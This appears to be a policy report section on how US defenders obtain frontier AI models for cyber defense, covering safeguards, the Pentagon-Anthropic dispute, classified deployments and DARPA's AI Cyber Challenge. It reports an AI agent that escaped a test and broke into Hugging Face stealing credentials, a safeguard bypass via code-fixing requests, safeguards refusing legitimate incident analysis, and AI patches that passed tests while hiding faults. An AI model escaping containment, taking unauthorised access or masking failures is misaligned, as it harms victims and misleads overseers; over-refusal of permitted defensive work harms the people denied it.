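The model is now more widely available. Mythos 5.2, the current version, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But Fable has safeguards that block or limit some cybersecurity work, while vetted customers can get Mythos without those limits.

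By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse. A classified network couldn't meet that condition. Some verified customers are already exempt, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would run the checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

### Why Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The agent turned out to be running on OpenAI models that had escaped a test.

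After Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected an attack, its security team first tried to use commercial frontier models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that the team had tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work but not all of it.

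The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the team's systems.

An American classified network might not have been able to use a Chinese model, because officials would probably object to using one to analyze secret logs, even on a machine with no outside connection. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own hardware before an incident. Because approval is slow, a classified project would have to choose its model long before it needed one.

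Government customers can sometimes get a version of a model with fewer safeguards. Claude Gov is the version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security agencies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov's monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The court also described refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, which happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to let the agency do its work.

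There is a good case for safeguards on models that anyone can use. An analysis that helps an investigator reconstruct an attack could also help a criminal repeat it, and a provider that sees only the text of a request can't know who sent it. Hugging Face itself said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But the safeguards are least effective against a rival state that has its own models.

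### Giving verified defenders more access

One compromise is to base access on who the user is. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) proposes giving full-strength tools to qualified defenders at federal agencies, critical infrastructure operators and cleared contractors. The system would log everything they did and could enroll new defenders quickly during a major attack. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and acknowledges that the company has a commercial interest in the access rules.

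Ondrejka concedes that an intruder could steal a verified defender's password, and that an insider could misuse a model with its safeguards off. Logs would help investigators trace misuse but might not stop it in time. But attackers already have stolen accounts and unrestricted models that nobody monitors, so logged access for defenders might add fairly little to the danger.

In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access, each with fewer blocked requests. On one of Anthropic's hacking tests, the widely available Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent without its safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, a restricted model, scored 61.7 percent. A defender who can get the safeguards reduced may therefore not need the most restricted model.

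According to Ondrejka, nobody in Washington measures how long authorized defenders wait for the best available tool. Ondrejka also proposes publishing how often models refuse approved defensive work. Those figures would show part of the adoption lag that is now almost invisible.

Developers have a harder time verifying how their models are used on an isolated network. A developer that hosts its own model can check accounts, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Once the weights are on a classified network, only the government can do these things, so the developer has to rely on a contract and the government's good faith.

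### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed military customers to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude.

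In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Pentagon leaders didn't want a supplier to be able to veto lawful military operations.

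On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out.

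Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, and the Pentagon's chief information officer soon gave staff 180 days to remove its products. Under the ban, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, also told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. A state AI project in one of those laboratories could have lost its defensive model in the same way.

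Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, justified the designation in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and that this "raised material doubts" about whether the company would stop its software from working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to the operation. The company also gave evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the model is on Pentagon systems.

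The disagreement was about weapons and surveillance, but the ban also took Claude away from people who wanted it for cyber defense. Agencies applied the ban unevenly. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos in April, weeks after the designation.

### The June export order and the NSA

On June 5 a White House memorandum promised national security staff the most capable models "without delay". A week later the government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

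The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes this method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. The government's concern is still understandable, because a model that fixes a flaw has also found it, and an attacker could exploit the flaw before everyone installs the fix.

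According to unnamed sources cited by Defense One, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos, and the agency's red teams lost it because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. The loss resulted from an order meant to keep the technology away from foreigners. The agency may still have been able to use older versions under earlier arrangements.

The government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" US companies again about two weeks after the order, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported on July 1 that the government had then agreed to lift the controls. An interruption of two or three weeks might only delay a search for old flaws, but it could be disastrous for a team that relied on the model to detect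 intruders.

A developer can't switch off model weights that a customer has installed on its own isolated machines. A project with its own copy could keep using the model during a similar interruption, unless the government also ordered staff to turn it off. The project would still have to wait for the next version.

### Replacing Claude, and two court rulings

Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other vendors' models by September 10, and that he expected the rest to move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180-day limit had run out about a week earlier. Replacing a model across classified networks therefore took more than six months, even with a presidential order, although Michael said some major systems had finished switching months earlier.

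Michael said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. An unnamed official was less satisfied with GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, because it didn't let users build agents or connect their own software to the models. The official could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. An AI defender that runs thousands of tests on a program needs those connections, so a strong model available only through a chat window would be of limited use.

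Hegseth had relied on two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company went to two courts. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the designation under the older, narrower law, which covers the risk of an adversary sabotaging a system. The court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It noted that the government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

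On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation under a 2018 law. The majority read the law to cover any supplier that could manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the court wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that are never updated.

This argument is especially strong in cyber defense, because operators who need a new model every few months have to trust the developer again each time. But it applies to every AI vendor, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

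Anthropic's lawyer had argued in May that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude if the model didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

On October 13, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case. The second designation remains in effect unless a court overturns it.

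### Which restrictions bind everyone, and whether more vendors would help

Only the supply-chain designation is specific to government work.

| Restriction | Government defenders | Private defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release | Kept CISA out at first | Kept nearly all of them out |
| Safeguards on commercial models | Apply unless the agency gets a government version | Apply unless the developer has verified the customer |
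| Supply-chain designation | Applies at the Pentagon | Applies only to their work for the Pentagon |
| June 2026 export order | Cut off parts of the NSA | Cut off every customer at first |

Most of these restrictions don't apply to the labs that train frontier models. Anthropic used Mythos for several weeks before announcing it and needed no vendor's permission to do so. A state AI project that depends on outside vendors is therefore at a larger disadvantage against these labs than against private companies in general. The June order was an exception because it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

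Michael said the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, whatever one thought of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. Using several vendors protects a project against losing any one of them. If each of three vendors independently had a 10 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year would be 1 in 1,000.

But the chances may not be independent. A 2 percent yearly chance of a government order covering every frontier model would raise the risk of losing all three from 0.1 percent to about 2.1 percent. These numbers are invented, but such an order is conceivable. Anthropic warned that applying the June standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. Henderson pointed to another shared risk, that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or face a designation.

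A second vendor is of little use in an emergency if its model isn't already approved and installed, or if its safeguards block the same work. An open-weight model is the hardest backup to lose, because its developer can't withdraw weights that a project already has. Ondrejka wants the United States to fund American open models for classified and disconnected networks, since the best freely downloadable ones increasingly come from China. The American models might be weaker than the best closed ones, but a project could keep using them during a contract dispute.

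## Frontier models installed inside classified networks

Frontier models were running on American classified networks before the vendor disputes of 2026, and more have arrived since. In January 2026 Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-5.2 available in its Secret and Top Secret clouds, 35 days after the public release. This is the main evidence against a large adoption lag. But the lag ends only when defenders are using a model, and a model in a classified cloud may be used only to summarize reports.

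### How a vendor installs a model

A vendor can put a model in a government cloud or on the customer's own hardware. Microsoft and Amazon run isolated copies of their commercial clouds for classified work. To install a model in one of these clouds, the provider copies in the model's weights and the software that runs it. Agencies then send prompts to an address inside the classified network, much as a company would send them over the internet.

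Los Alamos ran o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on its own hardware. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), an article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived there in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the model's weights. Staff installed the model on Venado, a supercomputer that three national laboratories share. They used the model for general science at first, and for weapons research after Venado moved to a classified network.

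Either route needs modern chips inside the classified network. In December 2025, Microsoft was adding servers with Nvidia's H200 chips to its Secret and Top Secret clouds (Microsoft, 2025). Each server has eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory apiece, or about 1.13 terabytes. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter just fits, leaving about 130 gigabytes for the text it is processing.

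A developer normally can't reach a model on an isolated network or see its logs of prompts and answers, but OpenAI negotiated more control. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement in which OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models. A laboratory that wanted such a model on its own machines would need separate terms. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

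Government versions may refuse fewer requests. A Pentagon contract document described special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon says the phrase isn't in any active contract. Defenders would have good reason to want such a model, since refusals hampered Hugging Face's investigators, but the document doesn't specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

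To replace a model, staff have to bring in the new one, test it alongside the old one and then move users over. Tools built around the old model may need changes, because prompts that work well with one model can work badly with another.

### From Claude to eight companies

In November 2024, Palantir and Amazon's cloud division offered Claude 3 and 3.5 to defense and intelligence agencies on a network approved for Secret data. In February 2026 Claude was still the only leading model available in classified settings, according to Parameter.

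That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's announcements, because the company had been offering OpenAI models in its Top Secret cloud for a year. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also said the department had relied on a single model. The most likely explanation is that few military users had working tools built on the OpenAI models. If so, a model can be available in a classified cloud for a year without making much practical difference.

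Claude's replacements grew out of prototype contracts that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. All four contracts listed cybersecurity among the areas where the companies would refine their models. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement covering classified networks that lets it embed engineers in military commands. Google and xAI reached similar agreements.

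On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The eight are SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so not all eight are providing a frontier model. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details. A month later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* described the agreements as placing AI "directly in the hands of our warfighters".

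By September ChatGPT and Grok were in use on Maven, Palantir's military intelligence and targeting system, as Vincent reported.

### From public release to classified use

The gap between public release and classified availability can be calculated for five models.

| Model | Public release | Classified availability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | May 7, 2024, in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, but not yet approved for use | 420 days |
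| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | January 16, 2025, approved in the same cloud | 248 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | November 7, 2024, through Palantir and Amazon | 140 days |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | August 28, 2025, when Los Alamos announced classified use | 134 days |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | January 15, 2026, in Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds | 35 days |

The table's rows don't all measure the same event. GPT-4 was in the Top Secret cloud in May 2024, but Pentagon staff could not use it until the government accredited it, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). Microsoft (2025) announced authorization for the OpenAI service in that cloud about eight months later. GPT-4's gap would be 674 days if counted to that date. DISA separately approved the same service for Secret data in early February 2025.

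The gap probably shrank because later models could use a service that was already approved. When GPT-5.2 came out, Microsoft had to bring in and check new weights, but the cloud, user accounts and logging were already in place. That would explain why 35 days is much shorter than the 6 to 18 months of a typical authorization to operate (ATO). An agency that built its own defensive tool on GPT-5.2 would still need an ATO for the tool.

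These five may also be faster than average, since companies like to publicize quick installations. The Pentagon's May announcement doesn't name model versions, so it gives no comparable dates for Gemini or Grok. Mythos Preview can't go in the table because Anthropic never released it to the public, but the NSA was using it within weeks of its announcement.

Installing a model soon after its public release also doesn't keep a classified network up to date. OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on its classified network. In August 2026, an updated guide by Sanfilippo (2024) in *Azure Government* still listed GPT-5.2 as a recent addition to Microsoft's classified clouds, almost eight months after the model's public release.

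If a developer released a new model every 90 days and a classified network installed every third one after a 35-day delay, the network would have the latest model for 55 days out of every 270, or about a fifth of the time. The rest of the time, its defenders would be using a model one to three versions behind.

### What GenAI.mil offers

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, is open to more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, 2026, both approved at Impact Level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT arrived about eight weeks late, even though the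 portal was already running and handled no classified data.

The military version of ChatGPT offered chat, file uploads, shared projects and custom GPTs, which are copies of the chatbot with saved instructions. More features were to follow. The Pentagon expected staff to use it for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

The unnamed official who complained about being unable to build agents also said that GenAI.mil had no API, which lets other programs send requests to a model. Without one, someone checking a large program for flaws would have to paste in the code by hand. At five minutes per file, 10,000 files would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks.

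The Pentagon's own figures are very different. The War Department reported in May that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. "Agent" may mean different things in the two accounts. The Pentagon's total could include chatbots with saved instructions for filling in travel forms, which couldn't search a network for intruders.

One official's complaint about an unclassified portal also can't show what classified users have. Microsoft's OpenAI service is an API, so developers with access to it in a classified cloud could build tools that GenAI.mil users can't. However, Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026), published in January, listed better support for agents as future work. In September, Microsoft added a service for building and running agents to Azure Government,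 which is separate from its Secret and Top Secret clouds.

### Security work or office work

The publicly described uses of models on classified networks are mostly analysis and planning. The Pentagon said the May agreements would help staff combine data, understand situations and make decisions. Los Alamos announced o3 as a tool for national security science. Microsoft suggested using GPT-5.2 to reorganize old software and write tests for it, which is close to patching, but named no agency doing so.

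Military cyber leaders want frontier models for defense. Sutton (2026), testifying for the Pentagon in April, called it "imperative" to adopt frontier AI quickly and give it to cyber staff. That spring, General Joshua Rudd told staff at the NSA and Cyber Command that the two organizations had formed a joint task force to assess how to run Silicon Valley companies' models safely on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which cites Politico. A Cyber Command officer leads the group, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise.

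By then, Microsoft's Top Secret cloud had offered OpenAI models for more than a year. If the NSA and Cyber Command still needed a task force to work out safe deployment, those models had probably not reached many of the networks their staff defend.

Cyber Command is also building infrastructure for swapping models. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, wants operators to be able to switch to any vendor's model, or even an open-source Chinese one, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). A common approach is to put a standard interface between the tools and the models, so that a log-analysis tool sends the same request whichever model is in use. Engineers still have to test each new model, because two models may classify the same log differently.

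The budget for this work is small. Cyber Command first had dedicated money for AI in fiscal 2026, and MeriTalk reports that it was $5 million, for pilots in 90-day test cycles. By comparison, Anthropic offered Project Glasswing's members 20 times that amount in free use of a single model.

The best public example of daily AI defense on a military network comes from Army Cyber Command, which set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026. In about 45 days, the task force's 8 to 10 members built and trained agents that imitated human workflows, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. The command now has 17 teams, described as agentic mission elements and cyber protection elements, searching the Pentagon's network every day. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said humans still made every decision about risk.

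But Eubank has "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, partly because vendors charge for every piece of text the models process. So the Army's agents are evidence that a military command can adopt AI defense quickly, but not that it uses the frontier models on classified networks. The Pentagon's network has both classified and unclassified parts, and it isn't clear which the agents search. Eubank gave no figures for what the agents had found.

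The clearest case of a frontier model doing security work on classified systems is still the red-team test with Mythos, which was an exercise rather than a permanent defense. Agencies may have better examples that they keep secret, because describing a defense helps attackers avoid it. In July 2026 Senator Warren's office (2026) criticized the Pentagon for how little it had told Congress and the public about its use of AI on classified networks. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether defensive use is rare or hidden.

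### Memorandum 11

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, is meant to make fast installation routine. It gave military and intelligence leaders 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that agencies could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Its stated goal is to close the "capability gap" between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. The White House was acknowledging that the gap existed a month after the agreements with the eight companies.

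The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that national security staff depend on, or degrade or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A model on an isolated network already meets much of this requirement, since its developer can't reach it.

OpenAI's arrangement is a harder case because the company says it keeps full control over its safety software, and an update to a classifier could start blocking requests that defenders rely on. The government might regard such an update as a significant change that needs its approval. A clause about installed systems also cannot require a developer to supply its next model.

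The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for purposes including sharing threat intelligence and testing. A cyber defense team might be able to use a waiver to keep a model that the rest of its agency had to give up.

Agencies also had 120 days to start exchanging AI data and models across multiple enclaves, which are separately secured parts of networks. One laboratory could then bring in a model, test it and share the weights and test results with the others. If ten laboratories would otherwise each spend three weeks testing the same model, a shared test could save up to 27 weeks of work. Sharing would work best for an unmodified model, because fine-tuning on one agency's logs could make the weights too sensitive to share.

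It is mostly unclear whether agencies met the deadlines. The 90-day deadline fell on September 3 and covered a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a plan for computing facilities and a classified annex. The 120-day deadline fell on October 3 and covered the buying procedures, the exchanges, a security strategy and standard test methods. Outsiders can't check the annex, and the strategy and test methods go to White House officials before any publication. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil between the signing and the first deadline, but it had planned to do so since 2025.

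*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* was written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, by two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, describes the government as dependent on a technology it didn't design and can't replicate. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, says the memorandum keeps more of the Biden administration's policy than it changes. He also asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology.

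### Thirty days' early access

Executive Order 14409, signed three days before the memorandum, could sometimes give the government access to frontier models before private defenders. The NSA director uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

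Officials had until August 1 to design the system. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA had a key role in a new voluntary testing program by August 27, although its deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part.

Suppose the government gets a model 30 days before trusted partners and 60 days before the public. If installing it on a classified network took 35 days, as with GPT-5.2, the network would have it 5 days after the partners and 25 days before the public. If installation took 134 days, as with o3, the network would get it 104 days after the partners. The head start therefore matters most to agencies that can already install models quickly.

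However, access might not include the weights. The order doesn't require developers to hand them over, so a company could let officials use the model on the company's own servers and restrict how they use it. Officials couldn't send it classified logs, but they could still use it to find flaws in public code. For example, the NSA could search PHP's code with an early model without installing anything on a classified network.

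A state AI project might get a new defensive model before a bank or a software company does, but it would still be behind the private lab that built the model, which has it during training and testing.

### Open-weight models offline

A project can avoid much of this process by using an open-weight model. Its staff can download the weights, test them on the low side and carry them into the classified network without negotiating with a vendor. They can also fine-tune the model to refuse less, and run it without paying for each request. The running costs are mainly chips, electricity and staff, which could appeal to a commander worried about charges like those Eubank described.

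Microsoft's classified clouds can already run open-source models from its catalog, according to Microsoft (2025). Reflection, one of the eight companies in the May agreements, makes open-source AI, as DW notes. Chinese open-weight models raise their own security and political questions.

An open-weight model still has to cross the air gap and get approval, so it saves only the time a project would have spent dealing with a vendor. If the best open-weight model is six months behind the best closed one, the project does better to wait out two months of negotiations for the closed model. The open model is the better choice if a dispute or a ban holds up the closed one for nine months.

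The choice of model also depends on the job. A somewhat older model may be good enough to sort alerts or notice an account logged in from two places at once, and the project can run it around the clock. Searching for unknown flaws requires the strongest model available, because an attacker with a better one may find what the defender missed. A project could run an open-weight model all the time and bring in a closed one for periodic searches, but it would need enough chips for both. Eubank expects the military will never have enough computing power.

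## Government programs that build AI tools for finding and fixing flaws

A government can also fund its own defensive tools instead of relying on a company's model. The best-documented American examples come from two contests held by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. Contestants built cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems from the second contest are free to download, but no public account describes a tool from either contest running on a classified network.

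### How an automated system finds and fixes a flaw

Suppose a program that opens PDF files crashes when a file contains one rare type of form. A cyber reasoning system starts by analyzing the source code. Older analysis tools flag lines that resemble known mistakes, but they raise many false alarms, so a language model reads the surrounding code and discards warnings that are probably false. If developers have just changed the program, the system concentrates on the changes.

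Next, the system generates inputs that might trigger the flaw. The standard tool is a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered files and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code. A small test program called a harness passes each file to the code under test. Random changes almost never produce a valid PDF with the right form inside. A language model can work out the format from the code and write a short script that creates such a file, which the fuzzer can then vary.

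To confirm the fault, the system runs the program with extra checks that stop it when, for example, it writes outside its own memory. An input that reliably sets off a check is called a proof of vulnerability. Models that skip this step can waste a lot of people's time. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers.

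A language model then writes the patch, using the crash report, the input that caused the crash and the relevant code. The system rebuilds the program, checks that the input no longer crashes it and usually runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. Some systems also fuzz the patched program for a few minutes or ask a model to judge the patch.

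The models' contribution is clearest in the second DARPA contest, which Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *SoK*. In laboratory conditions, an ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the contest's 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where the inputs had to follow stricter formats. The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, a result that Zhang and colleagues credit mainly to language models.

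### The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's first contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ran from 2014 to 2016, before large language models existed. The systems attacked and defended programs written for the contest, on an operating system used for nothing else. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the final in August 2016. According to DARPA (2016), it then became the first machine invited to a well-known hacking tournament for humans. The contest showed that a machine could find and fix flaws by itself, but not that it could do so in software people actually use.

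### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

The second contest used real open-source software, including curl and programs for handling medical images. The organizers planted realistic flaws in copies of the code. Most of these flaws were new and written by hand so that no model could have seen them in training. Forty-two teams entered. The top seven in the August 2024 semifinal each won $2 million and a place in the final, according to DARPA (2024).

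The final took place in summer 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. Nobody could touch the systems during that time. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Some tasks covered an entire program and others a recent set of changes. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two, and late answers earned less.

The finalists did much better than the semifinalists had a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

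| Result | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found, first count | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to submit a patch | Not published | 45 minutes |

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first announced 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in 10 projects, with patches for 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that engineers reproduced 27 issues, but that some weren't security problems and the projects had already fixed others.

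Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori won $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third. Team Atlanta scored 393 points to Trail of Bits' 219, largely because its system kept running while the second- and third-placed systems stopped partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues, who include Team Atlanta's leader, conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

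Reliability would be even more important on an isolated network, where the developers couldn't log in to restart a system that had stopped.

### What $152 paid for

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A task could be a proof of vulnerability, a patch, a verdict on another tool's report, or a bundle linking these, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, so $152 is not the average cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched, although this includes the cost of several teams working on the same flaw.

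DARPA may also have counted duplicates when it calculated the $152 figure. If it divided total spending by the number of successes, it counted about 2,360 successes. Even if every team had found, patched and bundled all 63 planted flaws and correctly judged all 13 reports, there would have been only 1,414. One system produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw before it crashed, which could explain much of the difference.

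Checking AI-written patches may cost more than generating them. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the inputs that triggered each planted flaw and asked them to write patches. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on a model from early 2025. Running the models cost $341 in total, but checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks.

Claude Code's patches for 53 of the 63 flaws passed every automatic test, but manual checks found that 20 of these patches were wrong. Some of the agents' patches hid a crash without removing its cause. One, for an image library, stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colors. The contest systems had the same problem to varying degrees. About 84 percent of Team Atlanta's patches were accurate, compared with 32 percent of Theori's.

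A patch like the one for the image library could seriously harm a state AI project. If it slightly changed how the training code handled data, the model might get worse without any error message, much as it would after careful sabotage. Engineers with security clearances would need to review such patches.

### What happened to the released tools

DARPA required all seven finalists to publish their systems as open-source software, so a state project could use them without a deal with a vendor. But when Chin and colleagues examined the code more than half a year after the contest, they found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams".

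The main reason was that the teams had built their systems for a Microsoft cloud environment that closed after the final. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Four of the seven teams later published local versions of their systems or instructions for running them locally. One of the four, Trail of Bits, now has a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025).

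Chin and colleagues built a framework, OSS-CRS, that runs such systems on an organization's own machines. They moved Atlantis to it and found 10 previously unknown flaws in eight open-source projects. Several of the researchers belong to Team Atlanta, so they had an interest in the framework's success, but the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, now hosts it. By the time Woeste wrote, Team Atlanta had used the framework to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, including PHP, and maintainers had fixed nine of those flaws.

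During the final, each system ran on an isolated network but had a few permitted connections, including one to the language models. An air-gapped laboratory would have to run a model on its own hardware instead. Only one team used an open-source model that it had fine-tuned itself, so there is little evidence of how well the systems would work with open-weight models.

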